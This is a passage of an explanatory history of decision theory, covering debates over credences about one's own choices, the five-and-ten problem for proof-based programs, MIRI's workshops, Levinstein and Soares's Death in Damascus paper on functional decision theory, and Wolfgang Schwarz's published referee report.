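Rabinowicz finds this reply convincing as far as it goes. He accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, and concludes that credences are not always betting rates. Hájek agrees, and gives an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it, so the bet would change the confidence it was meant to measure.

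Rabinowicz also describes a way to measure such a credence in principle. The agent agrees to trade a bet on A at price C and prize S before she learns whether she will have to buy it or sell it. Buying is worth P(A) × S − C to her, and selling is worth C − P(A) × S. If she has no idea which it will be and judges by the worse case, she accepts only if neither amount is negative, which requires P(A) to equal C/S. The deal gives her no motive to do A, since she may turn out to be either the buyer or the seller. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this uncertain, but the example still weakens the claim that there is no such credence to measure.

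### Levi's argument from certainty

Levi treats the bet and the choice as a single decision. Suppose A is better than B, and the agent can also buy a bet that pays a dollar if she does A. Even if the bet costs a full dollar, buying it and doing A is at least as good as any of the other three combinations. So, Levi argues, she should be willing to pay a dollar for the bet, which makes her betting rate 1 for A and 0 for B.

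Levi adds that an act is not an option for an agent who is certain she will not do it, even if it is in her power. If so, an agent with credences about her own choices would have only the best acts as options, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He concludes that she must not have such credences.

Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to take a package without being willing to take each part. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be ready to pull out and accelerate, but he will not accelerate if he doubts that he will pull out. Likewise, an agent who doubts that she will do A should not pay a dollar for the chance of getting a dollar back. Hájek adds that rational people need not be certain of their own rationality. Even if they were, they might not yet have worked out which option is rational, and they deliberate to find out. He also denies that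 certainty removes an option, since someone who is sure she will order the red can still order the white.

Levi answered in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, written in 2007 for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday. He kept the thesis, but in a passage that Hájek quotes he said that his argument shows credences about one's own choice to be incoherent only for someone who wants the principles of choice to rule out some options. That makes the thesis a condition on using decision theory to criticise one's own options, which is easier to defend than a general law of rational belief.

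### Whether the agent has evidence about her own choice

Price argues, without relying on bets, that from the agent's own point of view there is no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that she typically has more evidence than anyone else. She remembers what she ordered before, and she can feel a slight inclination towards the red that the waiter cannot see. It would be strange if she were the only one who could not have an opinion. He also objects that the thesis makes credences vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends, with no new evidence at either point.

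At the 2015 conference, Price suggested that a deliberating agent may have credences about her choice after all, but "muted" ones that do not guide her decision. Hájek reports this in his paper and calls it a retreat, because a muted credence is still a credence. This is one of the few recorded changes of position connected with the conference, and it came out of an argument between philosophers.

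James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, goes further than Hájek, holding that agents need credences about the choice they are making. Liu and Price quote his account at length. For Joyce, an agent's belief that she will decide on A is self-fulfilling. As A comes to look better than the alternatives, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and that confidence is itself evidence that she will. Once she is certain, she has decided. While deliberating, she may legitimately ignore other evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce also excludes these credences when calculating an act's value, and he says that reasoning from "I am likely to do A" to "I should do A" is always fallacious.

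Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. Joyce uses "self-fulfilling belief" for what Ramsey and Levi would call an intention. Both sides agree that evidence about the agent's habits does not settle her opinion about her choice the way it settles the waiter's.

In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price explain this using what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. Suppose the landlady of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to have it tomorrow. He can answer the question about tomorrow by considering his habits, but he answers the one about today by deciding whether to have toast. If she then asks whether he *expects* to have toast today, she is in effect asking him to decide again.

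They also answer Hájek's complaint about vanishing credences. Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now thinking it over. Reporting that she is still 75% confident would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. Such gaps occur whenever updating takes time, so the gaps that the thesis requires are not strange.

Liu and Price concede that some agents can predict themselves if words like "agent" and "credence" are used broadly. The guest may carry a phone that forecasts his orders, and one could count the man and his phone as a single agent. They also imagine two machines that choose at random. One tosses an internal coin and can estimate the result while the coin is in the air. The other unplugs its own processor and tosses that, so it cannot estimate anything until the processor is plugged in again. For machines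 like these, the answer to the conference's question depends on how they are built.

The defensible thesis is weaker than Spohn's. Liu and Price allow a deliberating agent to keep a record of an earlier credence about its choice, and to form a new one from tentative deliberation. They rule out only an estimate based on the kind of evidence an observer would use. Spohn and Levi's betting argument supports nothing stronger, unless one defines credences by bets.

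In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova replies that Hájek overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. Hieronymi describes a volunteer with a brain chip that lets scientists control her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She can therefore predict the walk, but Hieronymi holds that prediction and decision remain distinct even in this case.

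### Why the answer matters to CDT and EDT

EDT seems to need credences about the agent's options, because it relies on conditional probabilities, which are usually defined by dividing by P(A), the agent's credence that she will choose option A. If P(A) does not exist, the conditional probability is undefined. Rabinowicz suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic instead, which Hájek also favours for his own reasons. An EDT agent in Newcomb's problem could then use the 99% figure without any view about what she will do. Richard Jeffrey's original version of EDT would need some changes to allow this.

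CDT has a different difficulty, because it needs probabilities for the states that the agent cannot affect, and these may be tied to her choice by the formula above. This causes no trouble in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better whatever is in box B. It does in a case called Death in Damascus, where Death has predicted whether a man will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and is waiting in the predicted city. Which city is better depends on where Death is, so the man needs a probability for Death's location. If the predictor is nearly perfect, this requires a probability for where he himself will go.

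Let *r* be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Death is in Aleppo with a probability of about *r*, so the man survives with probability 1 − *r* if he goes and *r* if he stays. Whenever he leans towards one city, the other looks safer. The philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which the agent repeatedly raises his credence in the options that look better. Here the man's credence settles at one half. Hájek uses Skyrms's work, and a version of CDT that Frank Arntzenius built on it, to show that credences about one's own acts can be useful in a decision theory. In cases like this, the strong thesis is a bigger problem for CDT than for EDT.

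Philosophers have used both answers to the conference's question to bring EDT closer to CDT. Eells's tickle defence, described earlier, relies on an agent who knows her own inclinations so well that she learns nothing further from her act. Price started from the opposite answer, writing in 1993 that agents treat their free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except the actions' effects. On that view, an EDT agent can smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because she does not treat her smoking as evidence about the lesion.

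The answer to Newcomb's problem then depends on what counts as an effect. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, point out that if leaving the $1,000 *causes* the predictor to have filled box B, CDT also recommends taking one box. They argue that this possibility puts causal decision theorists in a dilemma. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, revives the idea of deliberation as a process in time, which he says has had only a minor role in modern theories of rational choice.

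### A program that chooses between $5 and $10

In what AI decision theorists call the five-and-ten problem, a program can take a $5 note or a $10 note. More money is better, and there is no predictor. The program has access to its own code and the rules of the situation, and it reasons by proving theorems. Even a sensible-looking program of this kind can take the $5.

Suppose the program searches for proofs about what each choice earns. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 note earns more than taking the $10 note, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. This rule looks safe, since taking the $5 does not earn more.

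The problem comes from the ordinary logical conditional, which Slepnev's agents also use and which counts as true whenever its "if" clause is false. A program that takes the $5 does not take the $10, so any sentence that begins "if I take the $10" is vacuously true of it, including "if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the program proved that it takes the $5, it could prove that last sentence in one more step. It would then compare $5 with nothing and take the $5, which would make its initial conclusion true.

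The program would first need a proof that it takes the $5. This seems circular, but Löb's theorem, which also explained how two copies of FairBot cooperate, provides one. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the program finds a proof of S.
2. According to S, the $5 note earns more, so the program takes the $5.
3. S is then true. Its first half is true because the $5 note is worth $5, and its second half is true because the program does not take the $10.

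So if S is provable, S is true. The program's axioms are strong enough to prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every theorem in this argument is true. The program can also prove "if I take the $10, I get $10" directly from the rules of the situation. This does not contradict S, because together the two sentences imply only that the program does not take the $10, which is true. The mistake is in the design, which uses the ordinary conditional to represent what *would* happen if the program took the $10. The program's code makes taking the $10 impossible, so the problem is another instance of FDT's difficulty with counterpossibles.

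The argument assumes that the program searches long enough to find the proof of S. With a shorter search, it would find no proof in favour of the $5 and would take the $10. A program that acts on the first comparison it proves might first prove one that favours the $10. The worse choice therefore depends on the details of the design, but it is still a problem if a program can choose worse because it searched for longer.

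### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The rule in Slepnev's conference talk prevents this failure by having an agent perform any act that it proves it will not perform. In the simplest version, the program first looks for a proof that it does not take the $10, and if it finds one, it takes the $10. It then does the same for the $5, and compares what the two notes earn only after both searches.

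The program never has to act on this rule, though the rule sounds perverse. As with Slepnev's chocolate, finding the proof would make the program do what the proof rules out, so no such proof exists if the axioms prove only truths.

There is then no proof of S either. S states that the program gets nothing if it takes the $10, but under the rules it would get $10. A proof of S could therefore be extended in a few lines to a proof that the program does not take the $10. Löb's theorem no longer gives a proof of S, because such a proof would now lead the program to take the $10, which would make S false. So the program finds no proof that the $5 note earns more, and it takes the $10.

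Slepnev's own agent needs no extra step, because it first looks for a proof that some act earns the best result, $10. If it proved that it does not perform some act, it would also have proved, vacuously, that the act earns $10, and it would perform that act at once.

The remedy has some drawbacks. The program cannot prove what it will do before it does it, although an outsider can by also assuming that the program's axioms prove only truths. If the program's searches are limited, it must search somewhat further for proofs about its own act than for proofs about the money, or it might find S and miss what follows from it. If its axioms were inconsistent, they would prove everything, and the program would take whichever note it checked first.

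### What the two problems have in common

In both debates, an agent evaluates each option by supposing that it takes that option, and it can also form beliefs about which one it will take. These beliefs can be self-fulfilling. The agent is also assumed not to have worked out all the consequences of its beliefs yet. Hájek remarks that an ideal reasoner who saw the best option immediately would not deliberate at all, and the program likewise has something to decide only because its search takes time.

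Slepnev's rule keeps the program from being certain, before it acts, that it will reject one of its options. The weak thesis requires roughly the same thing, but for credences rather than proofs. Levi wanted to avoid such certainty because he thought it removes an option. In the $5 and $10 problem, the program still considers the rejected option, but its conclusion about that option's value is useless.

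An EDT agent can run into similar trouble. If she is certain that she will take the $5, the probability that she takes the $10 is zero, so the usual formula for the value of taking the $10 divides by zero and leaves that value undefined. If she then assigns it a value below $5, she takes the $5 and her certainty turns out to be correct. Giving each option a small chance of happening by accident prevents this. Game theorists make a similar assumption when they allow for a player's "trembling hand", which Hájek cites as one use for credences about one's own acts.

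The $5 and $10 problem does not support the strong thesis, however. A program that is 70% confident that it will take the $10 can still work out what it would get from either note. The problem arises when the program is certain of its choice, and a program that uses credences, unlike one that relies on proofs, can predict its choice without being certain.

Joyce's account comes closest to describing the program's error. He allows self-fulfilling beliefs about one's own choice because the agent's confidence in an act grows as the act comes to look better. In the $5 and $10 problem, by contrast, the $5 looks better only because the program has proved something that implies it will take the $5. This resembles the inference from what one will do to what one should do, which Joyce calls fallacious. But the program's steps are valid, so telling it to avoid fallacies would not help, and its designer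 has to change its decision rule instead.

The philosophers' main papers do not discuss this problem. Hájek thanks the audience of the 2015 conference, but his references include no work from MIRI, and neither do those of the two papers by Liu and Price. The closest work these papers cite is a 1999 article by the logician and philosopher Haim Gaifman, who argued that credences about one's own acts involve a circularity that the standard theory cannot justify. Amanda Askell's blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) starts from Spohn, Levi, Joyce and Hájek and asks whether anyone could always predict a free agent, even with full information about her and no randomness in how she chooses. It is less clear whether AI decision theorists used the philosophers' arguments. Slepnev's rule did not require them, since it depends only on the assumption that the program's axioms prove no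 falsehoods.

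## MIRI's own workshops and a paper written with a philosopher

MIRI also held its own research workshops, where visitors spent a few days working on its problems. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 of them between November 2012 and July 2018, nearly all in Berkeley. MIRI named the participants of 23. At least five of those participants were academic philosophers, none of whom seems to have attended after August 2015. The table covers the workshops that philosophers attended and the main ones on decision theory.

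| Workshop | Main subject | Participants | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | decision theory | 11 | Kenny Easwaran |
| November 2013 (Oxford) | logic and probability | 11 | Catrin Campbell-Moore, Gregory Wheeler |
| December 2013 | logic and probability | 13 | Gregory Wheeler |
| May 2014 | decision theory, tiling agents | 9 | none |
| May 2015 | decision theory | 9 | none |
| June 2015 | decision theory | 11 | Preston Greene |
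| August 2015 | decision theory | 11 | Benjamin Levinstein |
| June 2016 | agent models, multi-agent dilemmas | 20 | unknown |
| August 2016 | decision theory, logical counterfactuals | 9 | none |

The May 2014 workshop was typical. Its second subject was the problem of tiling agents, which build successors like themselves. Fallenstein later presented the same problem in Cambridge. MIRI described the nine participants as "veterans of past workshops" in its announcement but did not give their fields. Three were software engineers at Google, five worked in mathematics or theoretical computer science at universities, and the ninth was Yudkowsky, of MIRI. In the same announcement, MIRI invited people with "a strong mathematics background" to apply for future workshops.

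The June 2016 workshop, part of a series on robust and beneficial AI, was about designing agents that take account of how their actions affect their environment and other agents. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, twenty people came, from institutions including Oxford, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. MIRI did not name them, but some may have been philosophers.

In September 2013 Easwaran spent a week at a MIRI workshop with Yudkowsky, Slepnev, Wei Dai and Gary Drescher. The group looked for well-posed problems in decision theory, made some progress on formalising UDT and invented new puzzles, including the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. Twenty months later Easwaran presented his classification of Newcomb-style problems at the 2015 Cambridge conference, held at Newnham. His project may owe as much to the workshop as to the conference, though nothing shows that it began at either.

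Greene came to Berkeley a few weeks after speaking in Cambridge. Levinstein, then at Oxford, attended the three-day workshop that August with Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI meant these introductory workshops to start collaborations, and within two years Levinstein and Soares had written a paper together.

### Death in Damascus, with a price on escape

MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced *Cheating Death in Damascus* that March as an introduction to FDT. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented it in May at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle, a conference for philosophers and others who use formal methods. A revised version, Levinstein and Soares (2020), appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

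Philosophers' intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle much, so Levinstein and Soares look for cases where nearly everyone will agree that CDT or EDT goes wrong. They begin with the Death in Damascus case described earlier, where a man must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. In their version, Death is a perfect predictor, the man values his life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1.

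If *p* is the man's credence that he will stay, it is also his credence that Death will be in Damascus, and CDT values his options as follows:

- stay: $1,000 × (1 − *p*)
- flee: $1,000 × *p* − $1

If he starts out 90% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. CDT's recommendation is unstable because it switches to the other city whenever he settles on one.

Joyce and Arntzenius use Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the man revises his credence until neither option looks better. Here this happens when *p* is 0.5005 and each option is worth $499.50. At that point, Joyce permits either choice, while Arntzenius thinks CDT tells the man only what to believe about his choice, not what to do. Levinstein and Soares object that a decision theory should guide action. To give CDT a definite recommendation, they let the man toss a mental coin whose bias matches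 his credences, though Death can foresee how it will land.

He then dies every time, and almost half the time he has also paid $1 to flee. At the moment of choice, CDT assigns each city a value of $499.50, even though he is certain he will die. Under both EDT and FDT, he should stay. An FDT agent supposes that if its decision function outputs "flee", Death will be in Aleppo and it will lose both its life and the dollar, but if the output is "stay", it will lose only its life.

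An objection over one dollar is weak, so the paper turns to a case with higher stakes, which Arif Ahmed, an organiser of the Cambridge conference, had published in 2014. Travel to Aleppo is now free, but the man can pay $1 for a truly random coin and flip it to decide which city to go to. Death can predict whether he will buy the coin but not how it will land. He has an even chance of living if he buys it and is sure to die if he doesn't.

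CDT nevertheless advises against buying the coin. Wherever Death is, the coin gives the man a 50% chance of going to the other city, which is worth $500, minus the $1 he paid. Choosing a city himself always looks worth at least $500, because he thinks Death is at least 50% likely to be in one of the two cities and he can go to the other. So he turns down the coin to save a dollar. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even a committed causal decision theorist would do this. They concede that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, and they intend their next case to rule out that defence.

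### Climbing Mount Olympus

In Death on Olympus, the man can go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus for free, or he can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death does not find him, he lives forever, which he values at $1,000. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501. So dying there leaves him $500 ahead, and surviving there leaves him $1 behind. His payoffs are:

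| The man goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus has the lowest figure in every column, so both cities causally dominate it. Every standard version of CDT therefore rules out climbing it, whatever its defenders think about unstable cases. The only exception Levinstein and Soares know of is an unusual version by Wolfgang Spohn, which also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

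Since Death predicts perfectly, he and the man always end up in the same place, so only the values on the diagonal are possible. These are 0 for Aleppo, 0 for Damascus and 500 for Olympus. An FDT agent calculates these same values by intervening on the output of its decision function. In its graph, arrows run from that output to both the agent's journey and Death's, so setting the output to "Olympus" puts Death on Olympus too. The agent chooses Olympus because it has the highest value.

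EDT also recommends the climb, because going to Olympus is conclusive evidence that Death will be there. But Levinstein and Soares argue that only FDT recommends it for the right reason. They say an EDT agent treats the link between the man's choice and Death's location like any other correlation, whereas an FDT agent recognises that the link would hold whichever place the man chose.

This may add little to Newcomb's problem. Without Damascus, the table is a Newcomb problem with different payoffs. Aleppo beats Olympus by $1 if Death is in Aleppo and by $500 if Death is on Olympus, yet people who climb Olympus end up $500 better off than people who go to Aleppo. Philosophers who take both boxes already accept that the dominant act can go with the worse result, and they can give the same answer here.

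With Damascus restored as an option, however, she can no longer be sure of her choice and still approve of it, as a two-boxer can. In Death on Olympus, a CDT agent who becomes sure of going to either city will want to go to the other, and one who becomes sure of climbing will want not to. The case therefore raises both complaints against CDT, and a defender has to answer them together.

### The blackmail letter and the termites

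EDT gives the recommended answer in all three Death cases, so Levinstein and Soares need a different case against it. They use XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein had described in 2015. ("XOR" is the logician's "exactly one of the two".)

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy but honest finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000. He sends it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

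- the rumour is false, and she will pay on receiving the letter
- the rumour is true, and she will not pay on receiving it

She receives the letter, which explains all this. For an EDT agent, paying is good news, because someone who has the letter and pays has no termites. She expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays.

But paying does not affect whether the house has termites. A homeowner who would pay receives the letter only when her house is sound, so she gives away $1,000 for nothing. One who would refuse receives it only when her house is infested, and she would have had to deal with the termites anyway. The two kinds of homeowner have termites equally often. A CDT agent refuses, since paying cannot cause the house to be sound.

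An FDT agent also refuses. Its graph has an arrow from its decision function to the predictor but none to the termites. If *t* is the probability of termites, the paper gives these values:

- pay: −$1,001,000 × *t* − $1,000 × (1 − *t*)
- refuse: −$1,000,000 × *t*

Refusing comes out $1,000 ahead for any *t*. (The first sum charges the homeowner for paying even when there are termites, although a payer would then receive no letter. Correcting this reduces the advantage to $1,000 × (1 − *t*) but doesn't change the verdict.)

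Levinstein and Soares prefer XOR blackmail to the smoking lesion problem for two reasons. The smoking lesion problem requires the agent to be uncertain about her own desires, and Eells's tickle defence gives EDT a way to recommend smoking. They hold that this defence does not work for XOR blackmail.

### Two cases in which FDT's own answer is unclear

The paper also discusses two examples from the philosophical literature that are harder for FDT. In the first, by Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would prefer a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and she very much wants to live.

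On Joyce's version of CDT, the more the agent leans towards pressing, the more she suspects she is a psychopath, so she ends up nearly certain not to press. Levinstein and Soares think this is almost right. FDT's advice depends on what psychopathy is. They suggest that a psychopath is someone disposed to act in certain ways, and these dispositions depend on the agent's decision function. An FDT agent can then reason simply that if it pressed the button, it would be a psychopath, so it never presses.

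Joyce has discussed the second case at length. An agent who cares only about her fellow citizens is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

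For a CDT agent this is another unstable case, because leaning towards shooting makes her suspect that she has the lesion. Deliberation ends when she gives the lesion a probability of one quarter, since shooting is then worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as not shooting. If the correlation between shooting and the lesion were nearly perfect, she would shoot about a quarter of the time and almost always miss, averaging about −7.5, while someone who never shoots gets 0.

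It is hard to say what FDT recommends here. The lesion affects whether people shoot, so the obvious graph has an arrow from the lesion to the decision function. But FDT's output for given inputs is a mathematical fact, which a brain lesion can't change. Levinstein and Soares conclude that the story is incomplete and choose one of many possible ways to complete it. In their version, the lesion influences which of two built-in programs the agent has. One program shoots automatically with probability *y*, and the other holds fire automatically with probability *y*. Otherwise, both do whatever FDT recommends.

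FDT's recommendation matters only in the remaining cases, which make up a proportion 1 − *y* of the total. In these, the agent has the usual one in five chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Overall, recommending "shoot" adds 2 × (1 − *y*) to the expected value, which is positive, so the agent shoots.

Levinstein and Soares admit that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, but they attribute this to factors that an agent following FDT can't control. Causal decision theorists say much the same about Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers do worse because of a prediction they can no longer affect. Both sides sometimes excuse a poor average result by pointing to something the agent doesn't control, but they disagree about what an agent controls. Average results can't settle this disagreement, because each side uses its own view of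 control to decide which results count.

### What the paper leaves undefined

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Levinstein and Soares admit that FDT needs an account of counterpossibles and that nobody has one. They add that FDT also lacks a theory of when two algorithms are similar. A predictor may have only a decent approximation of the agent in mind. They want the predictor's forecast to vary with the agent's output even then, but they cannot say how close the approximation has to be.

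It is also unclear when a prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. In the conference version, Soares and Levinstein assumed that good predictors use the same procedure as the agent or a similar one. They dropped this assumption in the journal version. In the later manuscript, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death may look the man up in an appointment book. If the man believes that the book reliably lists where he will be, FDT treats its entries as depending on his decision.

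The same manuscript has a new example that points the other way. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and a predictor uses only eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes because the prediction does not depend on its algorithm, even though the predictor is right about blue-eyed people 99% of the time. A good record is therefore not enough to make a prediction depend on the agent's algorithm. The paper gives no general rule for when a prediction does depend on it, though a note acknowledges that FDT needs one.

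Levinstein and Soares say these gaps do no harm in the paper because the right dependencies are clear in every problem they discuss. That is plausible for the Death cases and the termites, but hard to reconcile with the button and the lesion, where they had to choose between several possible graphs and a different choice could have changed the answer.

### What co-authorship changed

Yudkowsky and Soares published their own long paper on FDT later in 2017. The two papers use the same equations and share an author, so their differences give some idea of Levinstein's influence.

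The most striking difference is in the choice of cases. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent boxes and mechanical blackmail, in which an FDT agent accepts a loss it could plainly avoid because a policy of accepting it does better on average. Levinstein and Soares leave out all three. They mention the part of the theory that philosophers find hardest to accept mainly in a note, saying that their favoured version of FDT differs from CDT in further ways that "need not concern us here". A reader could accept everything the journal article recommends without agreeing that an agent should leave $1,000 behind when it can see that the other box is full.

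The decision to present a more modest theory was not Levinstein's alone, because MIRI had its own reasons for this restraint. In its announcement, MIRI described FDT as a broad category that "makes fewer philosophical commitments than UDT" and is easier to explain. It added that its researchers tended to hold further views, about updatelessness and about probabilities for logical facts, that were further from mainstream decision theory. But Soares was less restrained when he wrote with Yudkowsky, which suggests that the co-author or the intended readers made some difference.

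The arguments differ too. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust intuitions about cases, which they think change with the wording, and hold that "utility has primacy". Levinstein and Soares treat clear intuitive verdicts as data for choosing between theories, as many philosophers do. They say Newcomb's problem can't settle that choice because intuitions about it conflict. They also describe their opponents' views in more detail, following Joyce's account of deliberation step by step before criticising it. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly mention such procedures as complications that FDT can do without.

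The two papers also differ in how they describe a shared weakness, the difficulty with counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "technical rather than philosophical" and point out that mathematicians reason about unproved claims all the time. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT cannot succeed without either a better theory of counterpossibles or a formulation that avoids them.

Neither side withdrew a claim in these exchanges, but the paper is evidence that a view was spreading. The philosopher Levinstein used a leading journal in his field to defend the idea that an agent controls what other copies of its algorithm do, which causal decision theorists deny. It is unclear whether the 2015 workshop persuaded him or he already leaned that way.

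The papers give little information about who else helped. In the conference version, Soares and Levinstein acknowledge MIRI's funding and thank nobody for comments, though they credit Andrew Critch, a regular at MIRI's workshops, with the phrase that one's decision procedure is "not local to your own mind". They say FDT came out of largely unpublished discussions among several collaborators. The journal manuscript is anonymous, as refereeing required. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge MIRI's funding, and they cite a 2015 conversation with one philosopher, Joyce. It may have taken place at Newnham, where he and Soares both spoke that year.

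### Reception

The *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the revised paper by November 2019, according to an update MIRI added to its announcement. The year before, after another journal had rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz had written *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the theory "has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy". The acceptance shows that a case for FDT built on examples philosophers already discussed could get through refereeing at a leading journal, though the referees may not have agreed with it, since journals often publish arguments their referees disagree with.

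Some of the later published work on FDT came from AI researchers, including the 2023 paper on mechanised causal graphs.

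## Wolfgang Schwarz's published referee report, 2018

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted a long paper on FDT to a philosophy journal, which asked Wolfgang Schwarz to referee it. Schwarz works on decision theory and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He describes the review in *On Functional Decision Theory* but doesn't name the journal. Yudkowsky and Soares had already revised the paper once when Schwarz recommended letting them resubmit it after major revisions. The editors rejected it instead. Schwarz found their decision understandable, since the paper still had serious problems and highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision.

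Schwarz doesn't normally publish his reports. He made an exception because the authors are well known outside academia, but he denied that the journal turned them away for being outsiders.

His post argues separately that FDT is wrong and that the paper was not ready to publish. He recommended against publication, but not because he disbelieved the theory, since he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers either. He expects a publishable paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, be positioned correctly in the existing literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. In his view, this paper met only the first of these standards.

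### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz's case against FDT starts with an example he calls Blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz asks, "How is that even relevant? You are being blackmailed." He thinks you should obviously pay, because you can no longer avoid the demand.

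Some defenders of FDT replied that the example is inconsistent. In a LessWrong thread about the post, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one commenter argued that an agent who would refuse never receives the demand, and that it doesn't matter if a theory fails in situations that cannot happen. This argument would work for a perfect predictor, but Schwarz stipulated a fallible one. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares consider fallible blackmailers too. Their FDT agent refuses even when she knows the blackmailer has predicted wrongly, so they cannot dismiss her situation as impossible.

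A better reply is that an FDT agent does pay if the blackmailer is fallible enough, as in mechanical blackmail. If ruin again costs $1,000,000 but the demand is only $1, the agent refuses only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. A reader named James made the general point on Schwarz's blog in October 2022, adding that one can use FDT to calculate how small a demand must be to be worth paying.

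Schwarz accepted this but did not think it saved the theory. His objection needs only one possible blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes but is reliable enough that FDT recommends refusing. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly targets one refuser in two million. A policy of refusing then costs 50 cents on average, less than the dollar demanded, so an FDT agent who does receive the demand refuses to pay and is ruined.

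Schwarz himself says that Blackmail is "not much of an objection". He finds it insane not to pay, Yudkowsky and Soares find it irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He at first also called FDT's advice in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma insane. He later withdrew the word for that case, which he called tricky, but he still thinks CDT gives the right advice there. Verdicts about cases cannot settle the matter, so much depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument, that FDT agents do better.

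### What counts as doing better

Whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents depends on whether one compares them only in the same situation or also counts which situations they get into. If both have received the $1 demand, the CDT agent loses a dollar and the FDT agent is ruined. If both see two full boxes, the CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000 and the FDT agent with $1,000,000. The CDT agent does better in both cases. But FDT agents receive fewer demands and see more full boxes, so they can do better overall.

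Schwarz says that CDT also does better when the right-hand box is empty. That may be true in his version of the transparent boxes, where the demon predicts whether the agent will take one box or two. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the prediction covers only what the agent would do if she saw both boxes full. An FDT agent who finds that box empty therefore gains nothing by leaving the $1,000, and takes it as a CDT agent would.

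Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count the situations agents get into, at least where these result from their own dispositions. The question is then which decision rule an engineer should give an agent so that it gets the most utility over its lifetime. Schwarz sees no guarantee that the answer is FDT, because somebody might offer FDT agents only bad options. Commenters objected that somebody might do the same to CDT agents. That is true, but it supports his view that the answer depends on the environment.

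In January 2019, Schwarz granted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population than purely selfish CDT agents, but he denied that this average is the right test. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however these came about, and he expected selfish CDT agents generally to win on that test. He admitted that he could not prove his test was more adequate. Neither test is neutral, because CDT picks the act that does best with the agent's situation held fixed. A test that holds the situation fixed will therefore favour CDT, while one that counts how the situation arose will favour FDT.

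Schwarz also proposes making an agent resist blackmail and cooperate with its twin by changing what it cares about. In his twin case, two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If each prisoner minds her twin's years as much as her own, she wants the lowest total. When her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. When her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so a CDT agent with these concerns will stay silent. Similarly, a proud victim who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than give in has reason to refuse. Schwarz thinks evolution may have given people such motives, and refers to work by Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn. His caring CDT agent would still take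 both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises in a world like ours.

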